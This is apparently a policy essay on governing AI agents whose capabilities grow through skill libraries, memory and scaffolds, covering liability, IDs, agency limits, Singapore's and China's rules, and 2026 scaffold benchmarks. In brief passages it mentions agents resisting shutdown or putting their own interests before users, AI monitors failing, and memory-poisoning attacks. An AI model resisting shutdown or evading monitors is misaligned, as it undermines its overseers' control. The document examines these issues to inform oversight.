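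*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the July bill, explains that the bill replaced that clause with a ban on new state duties for developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses that deploy AI, but they probably couldn't require a developer to publish fresh test results for a model with its library attached, unless Trahan's November change survives and stronger state laws remain in force. Her new version would also add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold does something similar, but these duties may not cover it if no new model results.

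Supporters of company rules can answer that the duties need not stop at release. Ball and Ramakrishnan's regular reports would continue for as long as the company deploys the system, and the federal bill's verifier would keep working after launch. This is a good answer when the developer runs the service itself, because the developer then keeps the library and can test it at any time. If customers run the agent on their own machines and keep their own libraries, the developer may never see the entries, and its reports would describe only the product it shipped.

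## The case for regulating the agent or the deployed system

Rules on developers miss companies that build agents around someone else's model, so some researchers would base rules on the deployed product instead. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as the underlying model plus the parts that give it basic functions, such as memory and scaffolding. Under that definition, an agent changes as its skill library grows.

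Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, gives a technical reason for looking at the whole system. An ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer fixed in advance, whereas an agent works out what to do as it runs, using its goal, observations, memory and available tools. Testing the model alone therefore leaves out much of what determines the agent's behaviour. Foster adds that agents are harder to audit or upgrade because they run for long periods and accumulate information. But an agent can act only through its interfaces and permissions and within its computing budget. Foster does not discuss governance, but a regulator could check permissions much more easily than weights.

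### Liability for the people around an agent

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) compares AI agents with human agents, such as brokers or trustees, who act for someone else and often know more than that person. His example is a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents.

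Kolt argues that the usual remedies of agency law work badly for software, and he does not propose applying that law to it directly. Fines and prison do not deter an AI agent that places no value on money or freedom. A developer could train it to value them, but the agent might then resist shutdown or put its own interests before its user's. Human supervisors cannot keep up with the agent's speed, and AI monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch.

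He would therefore hold people and companies liable. Several of them may have contributed to a harm, so he would ask who could have prevented it and who has the resources to repair it. He would consider who had access to safety test results and who had the power to change the agent's design or operation. A rule based only on control would encourage operators to supervise their agents less.

Kolt's test suits a skill library because it does not depend on who trained the model. Under the test, liability falls on whoever keeps the library and can change it, which in the running example is the developer. If a separate company ran the scaffold and the library, much of the liability would probably move to that company. Kolt notes that the EU already places duties on companies that substantially modify certain AI systems.

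Kolt also draws on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law. Under it, a principal, the person for whom an agent acts, is liable for negligence in choosing, training, keeping or supervising that agent. By analogy, a company could be negligent if it kept an AI agent in service for six months without checking what the agent had saved, even if the tests at release were sound. But this liability covers only foreseeable harm, and the company could argue that it had no reason to expect harmless routines to become dangerous in combination. Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

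The Restatement also expects more care from an agent with special skills. Kolt worries that a similar rule for AI would discourage the richest developers from building specialised agents and leave that work to less careful companies. Skill libraries complicate such a rule because a general-purpose agent can become a specialist through use, without anyone deciding to build one.

It may also be unclear who the principal is. To identify the principal, legal scholar Anat Lior would look at involvement, supervisory power and direct control over the agent's actions, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026). *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) argues that the ultimate principal is always a human, who may be liable for what the agent does. In the running example, the customers choose the tasks and the provider decides what the scaffold saves, so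 both have some control.

Liability applies mainly after something has gone wrong. It gives the company a reason to retest the product, but only if the company expects lawsuits to cost more than testing. That incentive weakens for the disasters that frontier laws address, because the damage could far exceed what the company could pay. Kolt would add ways to watch agents while they work, including activity logs, real-time monitoring and identifiers.

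### Identifiers and certificates

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system (roughly, one user's chat session). The ID would contain a unique code and could link to information such as test results, past incidents, the system's standing instructions or its external memory. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

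In one example, a user sets up an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents through different AI providers, and the telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, investigators trace those IDs to the original agent and ask its provider who was running it. Tracing calls this way requires IDs that work across companies. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one provider's domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet.

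Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper adds certificates. A provider, user or outside auditor would vouch for a claim about an instance, which might be what tools the agent can use or how capable it is after changes made since training. Anyone dealing with the agent could check the certificate through the agent's ID. A capability certificate would cover the library in the running example, because it describes what the whole system can do. But checking it would probably require analysing the agent's activity log, and nobody has yet found a way to do that without exposing private information. Chan and colleagues also leave open when a certificate should lapse, though they note that claims about an agent's future behaviour may become outdated as it runs longer.

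TRUSTe, now called TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. A certificate for an agent would likewise be of little use if the certifier had not tested the agent with its skill library attached.

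The basic ID that Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 would contain a system card (the developer's description of the system and its tests), a list of incidents, and links to related instances. It would not record the library, and they include external memory only as a possible extra. A provider could update the system card as the library grew, but they point out that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its card.

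IDs also work only when someone asks for them. A bank can refuse a payment from an agent that has no ID, but an agent breaking into a network doesn't have to show one. For the cyber risk in the running example, IDs would mainly help investigators afterwards, if the agent had also used services that recorded its ID.

### Measuring how independently a system acts

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would regulate agency itself, which they separate from intelligence. They measure it along three dimensions:

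- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences from one task to another.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking a human.
- Goal persistence is how determinedly it keeps pursuing a goal after its first attempts fail.

They propose measuring these traits inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations during scenarios that show more or less of a trait, then train a simple classifier called a linear probe to detect the trait from them. Yida Chen and colleagues earlier used such probes to read a chatbot's internal estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let users change the estimates with sliders.

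Boddy and Joseph want similar sliders for agency. A probe for one dimension supplies a direction v, and the system adds a multiple of it to the activations h at selected layers:

h_new = h_old + α v

A positive α pushes the model towards more of the trait, and a negative α towards less. Another probe measures the result, and a controller adjusts α until the reading matches a target between −1 and 1. The scale of α would be set so that a value of 1 shifts the reading by one standard deviation on a standard set of tests. Settings should then mean the same thing on different models, which a legal limit would require.

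Regulators could require tests before deployment, set lower limits for sensitive uses and ban systems above a fixed ceiling. Insurers could charge more for systems with greater agency. Boddy and Joseph's paper contains no experiments on agency, and they acknowledge that their approach still needs testing on different kinds of agents.

They do not discuss memory or skill libraries, and their measure would detect only some of the effects of either. Activations depend on the text in the context, so a saved instruction never to ask permission could raise the reading for independent operation, which the controller would then lower. A saved program for scanning networks adds ability without making the model more independent, so the hazardous-capability score could rise while the agency reading stayed the same.

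Agency can also come from the scaffold. If the scaffold restarts a failed task 200 times, the system is very persistent even if the model stops early each time. Each attempt could stay within a limit on the model's own persistence.

The method needs access to activations, which companies normally lack when they use another firm's model over the internet. Anyone running downloaded weights could switch the controller off.

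### Singapore's framework

Singapore's approach is more practical. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and published version 1.5 in May. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework applies to any organisation that deploys agents, including agents bought from another company, and that organisation stays legally accountable for what they do. The framework therefore covers companies that deploy agents without having trained a model.

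MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's launch statement, advises organisations to choose suitable uses, limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and decide when a human must approve an action. It also advises them to test the agent, restrict it to approved services and train its users. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists memory poisoning among the threats to consider. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false or harmful entry that the agent loads in later sessions.

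Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, says each agent should have its own identity, tied to the user or agent supervising it. The risk assessment considers how much error the task can tolerate, whether the agent accesses sensitive data, whether its actions can be reversed and how complex the task is.

These steps control tools better than they control stores. An agent with no access to a network cannot scan it, whatever programs its library contains. But a customer who wants help running a network has to grant that access. Agents that can write and run code can also make new tools, so approving a list of tools is not enough without also limiting what the code can reach. Memory poisoning differs from the problem in the running example, where nobody has attacked the library and its entries all work as intended.

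### The running example

| Proposal | What it covers | Who is responsible | What prompts a new check | The product in month six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt: liability | Decisions by those who build, run and use the agent | Whoever could best prevent or repair the harm | Mainly the threat of a lawsuit | The company may be liable if it never retested, but no one has to test before harm occurs |
| Chan and colleagues: IDs | Each instance | The provider issues the ID, which may lead to the user | A new session or a change of model | New sessions get new IDs, but the system's code stays the same |
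| Chan and colleagues: certificates | Claims about an instance | Whoever vouches for the claim | Left open | A release-day certificate is out of date |
| Boddy and Joseph: agency limits | How independently the system acts | Mainly the developer | Testing before deployment | The reading may not have changed |
| IMDA: deployment framework | An organisation's use of an agent | The organisation deploying it | The organisation's own controls | The result depends on whether it retests with the library attached |

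None of these proposals requires the developer to rerun the hazardous-capability tests once the library has grown. Certificates come closest, because an expiry date would require a new test. A careful organisation following Singapore's framework could also retest, but it would first have to decide that a larger library needed testing.

### When a changed or copied agent is a new one

Under the 2024 ID proposal, a saved session keeps its ID when a user reloads it, because earlier incidents may still help explain its behaviour. If a user continues a conversation in two separate versions, each gets its own ID with a link to the original. Combining two agents creates a new ID linked to both. Fine-tuning or replacing the model changes the part of the ID that identifies the system.

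No comparable rule applies to a growing store, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their main definition of an instance leaves memory out. Their rules assume that separate instances do not affect each other unless they interact or share something, and instances with a common skill library do share something. When one customer's session saves a program and another customer's loads it, the first session's history matters to the second. Linking every session to all those that contributed to its library would quickly become unmanageable. It would be simpler to give the library its own identifier and version number, and record that version in each session's ID.

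The 2025 definition includes memory and tools, so two copies with different memories count as two instances. This makes sense for tracing harm but is less useful for deciding what to test. Suppose two customers start with the same agent and separate, empty skill libraries. After six months, one library holds 3,000 routines for working on networks and the other holds 3,000 for formatting invoices. The first agent might score 45% on the hazardous-capability tests and the second 10%, so a test of one would be a poor guide to the other. But two agents whose invoice libraries differ by a few entries could reasonably share a test.

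A law also has to specify how much change makes an agent new. If every saved entry counted, the agent in the running example would become a new one about 16 times a day. Testing each time the library doubled, starting at 100 entries, would require only five tests in six months. But a single new entry can make a library dangerous by supplying the missing step in an attack, so a doubling rule would need other triggers too, such as access to a new tool or a new kind of network.

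An agent's time in service is a poor trigger for regulating copies, because a new installation can start with a finished skill library. A link to the original agent would reveal this if the provider made the copy, but a user could copy the files by hand without creating that link. Chan and colleagues recognise the same weakness in their rules for chat sessions, since a user can paste an old conversation into a new one.

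The definition can safely leave out some information. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency distinguishes an agent's state, which lasts for one task, from short-term memory, which lasts for one session. Neither carries over to later sessions, so a regulator could count only stores that persist between sessions.

### How many agents there would be

If 100,000 customers each start 20 sessions a day, counting every session as an agent would give 364 million agents in six months. Counting each customer's library as an agent would give 100,000, and counting the product as an agent would give one.

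Chan and colleagues answer that software can issue and check IDs automatically, as it already does with website security certificates, so IDs need not work like licences. An investigator would need to look only at the few involved in an incident. They recommend limited trials, starting where agents can do the most harm, such as making large payments or contacting people, and do not think a universal requirement is necessarily justified. Agents without IDs could still use these services, perhaps at a slower rate.

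This makes registration manageable, but testing would still have to be limited to a smaller group. A provider could sort customers' libraries by type, test a sample of each type and look more closely at libraries with many network tools, but only for libraries it can reach. Reid and colleagues describe how control weakens as agents cross company boundaries. One organisation that runs every agent in a system can change or stop any of them. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, none of them can reach the whole system, and on the open internet no central authority can either. A dangerous skill library could also spread between companies, and the company that built it could then no longer withdraw it.

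### Privacy and ordinary users

Testing customers' agents raises privacy problems, because a memory store can hold client names, passwords and records of people's work. Even an ID that omits the user's name can identify them if it links to the times and details of an agent's activity. Chan and colleagues warn that hackers could steal a provider's list of IDs and accounts, or a government could force the provider to hand it over. Advertisers and political campaigns might target agents that have learned a lot about their users.

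One safeguard they suggest is to have a trusted intermediary hold users' identities and release them only when needed, for example in a legal case. Another is to have an auditor test an agent's behaviour instead of reading its history. That would suit skill libraries, since the hazardous-capability tests produce a score without anyone reading the entries. The auditor would have to test a copy with saving turned off, or the agent might add successful attacks to the customer's library. If the score were high, someone would still have to read the entries to find the cause.

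People who run agents on their own computers have no provider to issue an ID. If banks and other services required one, these users would have to switch to a commercial provider or lose access. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Such a service could issue IDs but would not help a hobbyist run hazardous-capability tests every time a skill library doubled in size.

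Lawmakers could reasonably place the testing duty only on companies that provide agents to many customers. This would exempt individuals who download a dangerous library on purpose, but they would be unlikely to register or test their agents anyway.

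## Regulating the service: China's filing system

China's rules already focus on companies that provide AI to many customers. Anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China must follow rules on what the service produces. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also assess the service's security and file its details with the government. These duties do not depend on how much compute was used to train the model or who trained it.

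The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, built the filing system in stages with other ministries. Provisions on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos or rank search results, took effect in March 2022. Provisions on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-generated text, images, sound and video, followed in January 2023, and the Interim Measures for generative AI services in August 2023. Both later sets of rules use the 2022 filing procedure, so a rule written mainly for recommendation algorithms determines when the provider of an AI agent must report a change.

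### Who has to file

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public, according to the English text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. A developer that sells access to its model through a programming interface counts as a provider, as does a company with a chatbot app. Companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt.

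The filing duty is narrower, applying to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase that goes back to CAC regulations of 2018. Those regulations (English version by Creemers, 2018, in *Translation*) list forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming and mini-apps, along with any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or could incite them to particular activities. A general chatbot that drafts posts and answers political questions easily fits this description. An agent that only maintains companies' computer networks might not, and its provider might then have nothing to file, however dangerous the agent's skill library became.

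A service's suppliers may also have to file. The deep synthesis rules, in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), extend the duty to "technical supporters", organisations that give technical support to the company running the service. So when a company builds an agent on another developer's model, a case the US FRONTIER Act doesn't cover, the company would file for its service and the model's developer would probably have to file too.

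Local CAC offices handle a lighter procedure, called registration, for apps that simply call a model already on file. The 2025 national standard on generative AI security, translated in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), supports both filing and registration, according to its introduction. Registration saves small companies from repeating tests that the model's developer has already done, but those tests cannot cover a skill library that one of these companies builds later.

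### What a provider files and when it must update

The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (AGORA, 2022) require a provider to file its name, the form of the service, the area of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the content it intends to publish. The list ends with "other such information", so officials can ask for more, but it does not mention tools, memory or scaffolds. If the materials are complete, officials have 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display on its website or app. The online system records only the service and the algorithm technology it uses, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022).

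The security assessment is a separate step. The Interim Measures require it "in accordance with relevant state provisions" but do not name the provisions. These are probably the 2018 regulations, which use the same phrase about public opinion. Under them, the provider assesses itself or hires an assessor, then sends a report to the local cyberspace office and the police, who review it on paper and can inspect the company. The assessment covers security staff, checks on users' identities, activity logs, the handling of unlawful posts, personal data protection, complaints, and help for police and national security bodies. Because it concerns control of users and content, a provider could complete it without measuring what its model can do.

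Together, the 2018 and 2022 rules set these deadlines:

| Event | What the provider must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A covered service launches | Submit a security assessment report | Before launch |
| The provider adds a covered function, or new technology greatly changes the service and its influence on public opinion | Submit a new report | Before the change goes online |
| The number of users rises sharply and changes that influence, unlawful information spreads despite existing safeguards, or officials demand an assessment in writing | Submit a new report | Within 30 working days |
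| A covered service starts operating | File the algorithm | Within 10 working days |
| Any of the filed information changes | Update the filing | Within 10 working days |
| The service closes | Cancel the filing | Within 20 working days |

A provider that fails to file or update its filing gets a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, officials can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, at most about $15,000. Under the Interim Measures they can also suspend the service itself, which would cost a large company far more than the fine.

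### Does a growing skill library count as a change?

Suppose the company in the running example offers its agent to the public in mainland China, and officials accept that the service falls under the filing rules. Over six months, the service's name, form of service, area of application and type of algorithm stay the same. The only filed item that could change is the self-assessment report. The report would still be accurate if it described only the model, but if it described the library or gave a test score for the whole product, it would be out of date by month six and the company could owe an update.

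The duty to report therefore depends partly on how much the company wrote in its original report, which gives companies a reason to be vague. Officials can cancel a filing if the provider obtained it by hiding relevant circumstances, which offers some protection, but leaving out a library that was empty on release day would hardly count as hiding anything.

On a strict reading of the rule, every new entry would change the filed information. The company could group its updates but would still have to send one every ten working days, or about 13 in six months, each covering some 230 new entries. If officials took the 30 working days allowed for a new filing to review the first update, the company would send two or three more before they finished.

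The 2018 regulations have a more sensible trigger, because it depends on a major change in what a service does. But it applies only if new technology greatly alters the service's functions, technical methods or resources, and this in turn greatly alters its influence on public opinion or its power to mobilise people. A rise from 10% to 45% on hazardous-capability tests arguably meets the first condition, but it doesn't meet the second, since breaking into a network is not a way of influencing public opinion.

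A different library could meet both. Suppose the agent had spent six months saving routines for running hundreds of social media accounts, writing posts in different voices and organising chat groups. The weights would again be unchanged, but the service's power to mobilise people would have grown greatly, and the provider would have to submit a new assessment. The deadline would still be hard to apply, because the report is due before the new technology or function goes online and a library that grows entry by entry has no launch date.

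The deep synthesis provisions require a security assessment when a provider puts new products, uses or functions online, but again only if they have public opinion properties. The company would have a better reason to retest under the 2022 provisions, which require providers to regularly assess their "algorithmic mechanisms, models, data, and application outcomes". This duty applies even when nothing has changed, and "data" and "application outcomes" are broad enough to include a library and what the agent does with it. But the provisions do not specify how often to assess or which abilities to test.

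Chinese law does address memory stores as a privacy matter. Under the Interim Measures, a provider must not collect unnecessary personal information or illegally keep inputs and usage records that identify a user, and it must handle requests to correct or delete personal information. These rules could require a provider to delete a client's name from a saved routine, but the routine would work just as well without the name.

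### Would the tests detect it?

The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets out how to test a generative AI service. CSET's translation lists 31 risks in text, images and other output. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism and pornography, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in demanding fields such as medicine.

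The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks and updates it at least once a month. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random for people to check and at least 1,000 for software. In each sample, at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. Both checks use the model's unfiltered answers, so a provider can't pass by putting a strong filter on a weak model. In another test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

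Help with breaking into a network would probably fall under "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on that risk. With that minimum, a random draw of 1,000 would include about 25, and a model that gave prohibited answers to all of them could still score 97.5%. The refusal test is stricter, but it also checks one question at a time. In the running example, each step can be an ordinary request, such as listing the open ports on a machine. Under the standard, providers should answer everything that is not obviously extreme or aimed at producing illegal content.

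Question-and-answer tests also measure the wrong thing for an agent. They check what the model writes, whereas the hazardous-capability tests check whether the whole system can complete a task with its tools. If the company repeated the content tests on the model alone in month six, the results would be about the same as on release day, apart from changes to the question bank. The company might not repeat them, because the standard requires a new in-house assessment after "important model updates and upgrades", which it does not define, and a skill library can grow without any change to the model.

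Other clauses come closer to covering the library. Providers must regularly audit their development framework, code and other components, which could include the scaffold and perhaps the saved programs. But the audit is meant to find security flaws that an attacker could exploit, and a network scanner that works as intended may have none. The standard also bars data sources in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. That limit applies to data used directly as input for model training, so it would cover library entries only if the company later used them to train a model.

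The standard sets minimum requirements, so a provider could add multi-step tasks to its question bank and run them with the skill library attached. Officials who wanted to cover capability stored outside the model could ask for these tests without rewriting the Interim Measures.

### The 2026 documents on agents

On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued guidelines on agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Their definition covers more than the model. The full translation in Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China's first policy framework for AI agents* defines agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The guidelines treat long-term memory as a technology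 to develop, and call for more secure use of extension tools and measures to stop people using agents for automated attacks. The guidelines come much closer to the danger in the running example than any of the 31 content risks does.

Supervision would depend on where people use an agent. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators would decide which uses to allow and could require filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, they would rely on companies' self-assessments, information reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The agent in the running example would probably face the lighter rules at an ordinary software firm and the stricter ones at a power company, though its hazardous-capability score would be 45% at both. The stricter rules would protect the power company from the agent's mistakes, but someone planning an attack could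 sign up through the software firm.

Recall would be a useful power for stores, because a provider that keeps the library on its own servers could withdraw a dangerous entry at once from every customer who had not made a copy. The guidelines also propose platforms where agents would have digital identities and declare their capabilities. These declarations, like the certificates that Chan and colleagues suggest, would go out of date unless providers had to renew them.

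So far these are plans. The guidelines direct officials to "explore" an evaluation system for agent security and registration platforms, and set no deadlines or fines for companies. On 1 July, China's information security standards committee then issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. Because the committee's guidelines address the deploying organisation, they may also be useful for agents that a company keeps for its own staff.

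Separate rules on human-like AI interaction services have applied since 15 July 2026. A coding agent would probably fall outside them unless it also acted as a companion. The May guidelines warn that agents with human-like manners could cause addiction and emotional dependence among minors and the elderly. Memory could make this worse without any change to the weights, because a companion that remembers months of conversation is harder to give up.

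### How well the approach works

The main advantage of regulating the service is that the company closest to the public always has some responsibility. A firm can't avoid the rules by using somebody else's model, training a smaller one or moving capability into a skill library. Officials also have practical ways to enforce the rules. App stores must check that deep synthesis services have completed their filings and assessments, and the CAC can have rule-breaking foreign services blocked. During an inspection, a provider must explain its algorithms and supply the necessary technical and data support, which could include a copy of its skill library.

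Officials use these powers mainly to control content, which is the approach's biggest weakness against the risks that frontier laws address. Part of the reason, according to Geopolitechs, is that many Chinese experts think warnings about agents escaping control assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can still impose computing quotas, spending limits and access controls, or shut the system down. That is a fair reply for an agent that runs on the provider's servers, but a quota would have done little about a library as cheap as the one in the running example, and access controls help less when a customer wants the agent to manage a network.

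The Interim Measures exempt services not offered to the public, which leaves a second gap. A company could give its own staff the same agent, with the same 3,000 skills, and the Measures would not apply. The exemption protects research and ordinary business use, which would otherwise bring a huge number of organisations into the system. The US federal bill would make large developers report on internal use. If the Chinese company later released the agent to the public, the assessment would at least take place after the skills had been added.

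It is also hard to know how well the duty to report changes works in practice. In June 2023, five months after the deep synthesis provisions took effect, officials were still asking companies that had not filed to do so as soon as possible, according to Global Times. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models quickly. Neither source discusses stores, and a filing number on a website shows only that the company filed at some point. Outsiders would need the date and reason for each update to tell whether providers report changes in what their agents can do.

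## How much capability can be added without changing the weights

Whether a law needs to cover more than the model depends on how much ability a system can gain without any change to its weights. Several experiments in 2026 measured this by holding a model fixed and changing the software, memory or skills around it. The results range from a loss of several points to a tripled score.

### One model, two scores

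In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. The test consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

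The scaffolds differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. The model sees the game and any notes it chose to keep, but not the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness saves that reasoning and returns it with the next request. It also condenses the history when the conversation gets too long, a step called compaction.

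The two headline figures come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize also published results at matching settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Cost | Provider's scaffold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |

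At maximum effort, the provider's scaffold added about 36 points and cost a third less, so extra computing can't explain the gain. Because its reasoning is saved, the model no longer has to work out the game again before every move.

OpenAI had reported the same effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games while producing a sixth as many tokens. The official scaffold had discarded the reasoning, and it had also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

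It is debatable whether the provider's scaffold adds ability or the standard one keeps the model from using ability it already has. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and keeps that reasoning in its own products. Either way, testing a model for danger with a plain scaffold can give a score far below what the product on sale would reach.

Using different scaffolds also distorts comparisons between models. Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did so. Sol's score came from the standard scaffold, where Astra's best score was 62.7%. About 55 of the 92 points between the headline scores came with the new model, and the other 37 with the change of scaffold.

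Astra's notes lasted for one game, so this result doesn't measure a store that grows over months.

### Scaffolds, stores and extra computing

Without changing the weights, people can write a better scaffold, the system can build up a store of memories, tools or skills through its own work, or the operator can pay for more computing on each answer. Published results often combine these methods, but only the store keeps changing after release without anyone deciding to change it.

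Some of the most striking claims come from human-written scaffolds. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes an open-source scaffold that lets a model run programs and search a log of the game. With it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95%, against an official score of 30.16%, and wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. The two scores are probably not comparable, because ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and official scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish. Strands Agents was also promoting its own product.

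A scaffold like this can also contain much human problem-solving. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, warns that people can raise scores by writing detailed instructions or choosing tools for these games, without improving the system at anything else. ARC Prize's official leaderboard tries to discount such gains.

The effect of extra computing is harder to separate from the rest. An agent that edits its own scaffold usually attempts the same tasks many times in the process, and repeated attempts alone raise a score. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares scaffold editing with repeated attempts on the same budget. The tests used three models from Anthropic and OpenAI on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. One method kept the scaffold fixed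 and tried each task five times. The other ran five rounds, and after each round the model read the results and rewrote the scaffold.

Most of the apparent benefit of rewriting the scaffold came from having more tries. The original scaffold averaged 67.6% success on one attempt. With five attempts, keeping any answer that passed the task's own checks, it succeeded on 82.0% of tasks. The rewritten scaffold reached 69.7% on one attempt and 79.0% when any success in five counted.

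Wang and colleagues then tested whether the rewritten scaffolds helped on new tasks. The agent revised its scaffold using 45 tasks, and the researchers picked the best version using 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. With only 34 tasks, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points. Wang and colleagues also suspect that Terminal-Bench leaves little room for improvement, because a simple command-line tool is already enough for most of the tasks current models can solve.

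They found much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent plays one unfamiliar game for up to 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% with a fixed scaffold, 59.3% when it could also rewrite its memory, and 77.5% when it could also write skills and tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1%, 25.9% and 38.2% in the same three setups. The agents wrote small programs that compared successive screens or marked routes, and on one game these programs raised Terra's score from 11.8% to 100%.

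The researchers scored these agents on the same game the agents had been adapting to, and nobody tested the programs on a different game. The results show that an agent can gain a great deal by building tools for a problem it keeps working on, but not that the tools will help on other problems.

### Stores that grow through use

Some methods, such as Agentic Context Engineering, which Wang and colleagues discuss, leave the scaffold's code alone and let the agent collect written lessons from its experience. To find out whether these lessons are useful later, researchers have to compare the same system with and without them.

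*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) makes this comparison on simpler ARC puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. Each system worked through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, with each rule appearing eight times, each time with a new grid. The researchers then froze each system and tested it on 100 new puzzles based on the rules it had practised and 100 based on rules it had not seen.

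A system could ask for worked examples, but each example and each wrong answer cost one unit of a 16-unit budget, and failing a puzzle cost all 16. The benefit of the store is the share of spending it saves:

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

U₀ is the budget used when the researchers wipe the store before every puzzle, and U is the budget used when they keep it. A value of 0 means the store didn't help, and 1 means the system solved every puzzle without using any budget.

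| System | Saving on practised rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, keeping its own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model, with expert instructions on what to save | 0.74 | 0.07, within the margin of error |
| Qwen3.5-9B with further training of its weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |

The expert instructions told the model to build a skill library with one program for each rule, checked against the examples. Without them, GLM's spending on practised rules fell by about a quarter. GLM had written down every rule, but the scaffold showed it only six entries at a time and selected them before receiving the puzzle. It showed GLM the right entry on 40 of 154 occasions. Of two other scaffolds, one kept only general advice and the other never moved anything into long-term memory.

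None of the stores measurably helped with new rules, even though the new puzzles use the same 160 building blocks as the practice puzzles. Training the weights did help. With an adapter trained on GLM's replies, Qwen solved about half of the new puzzles, compared with at most about a quarter before.

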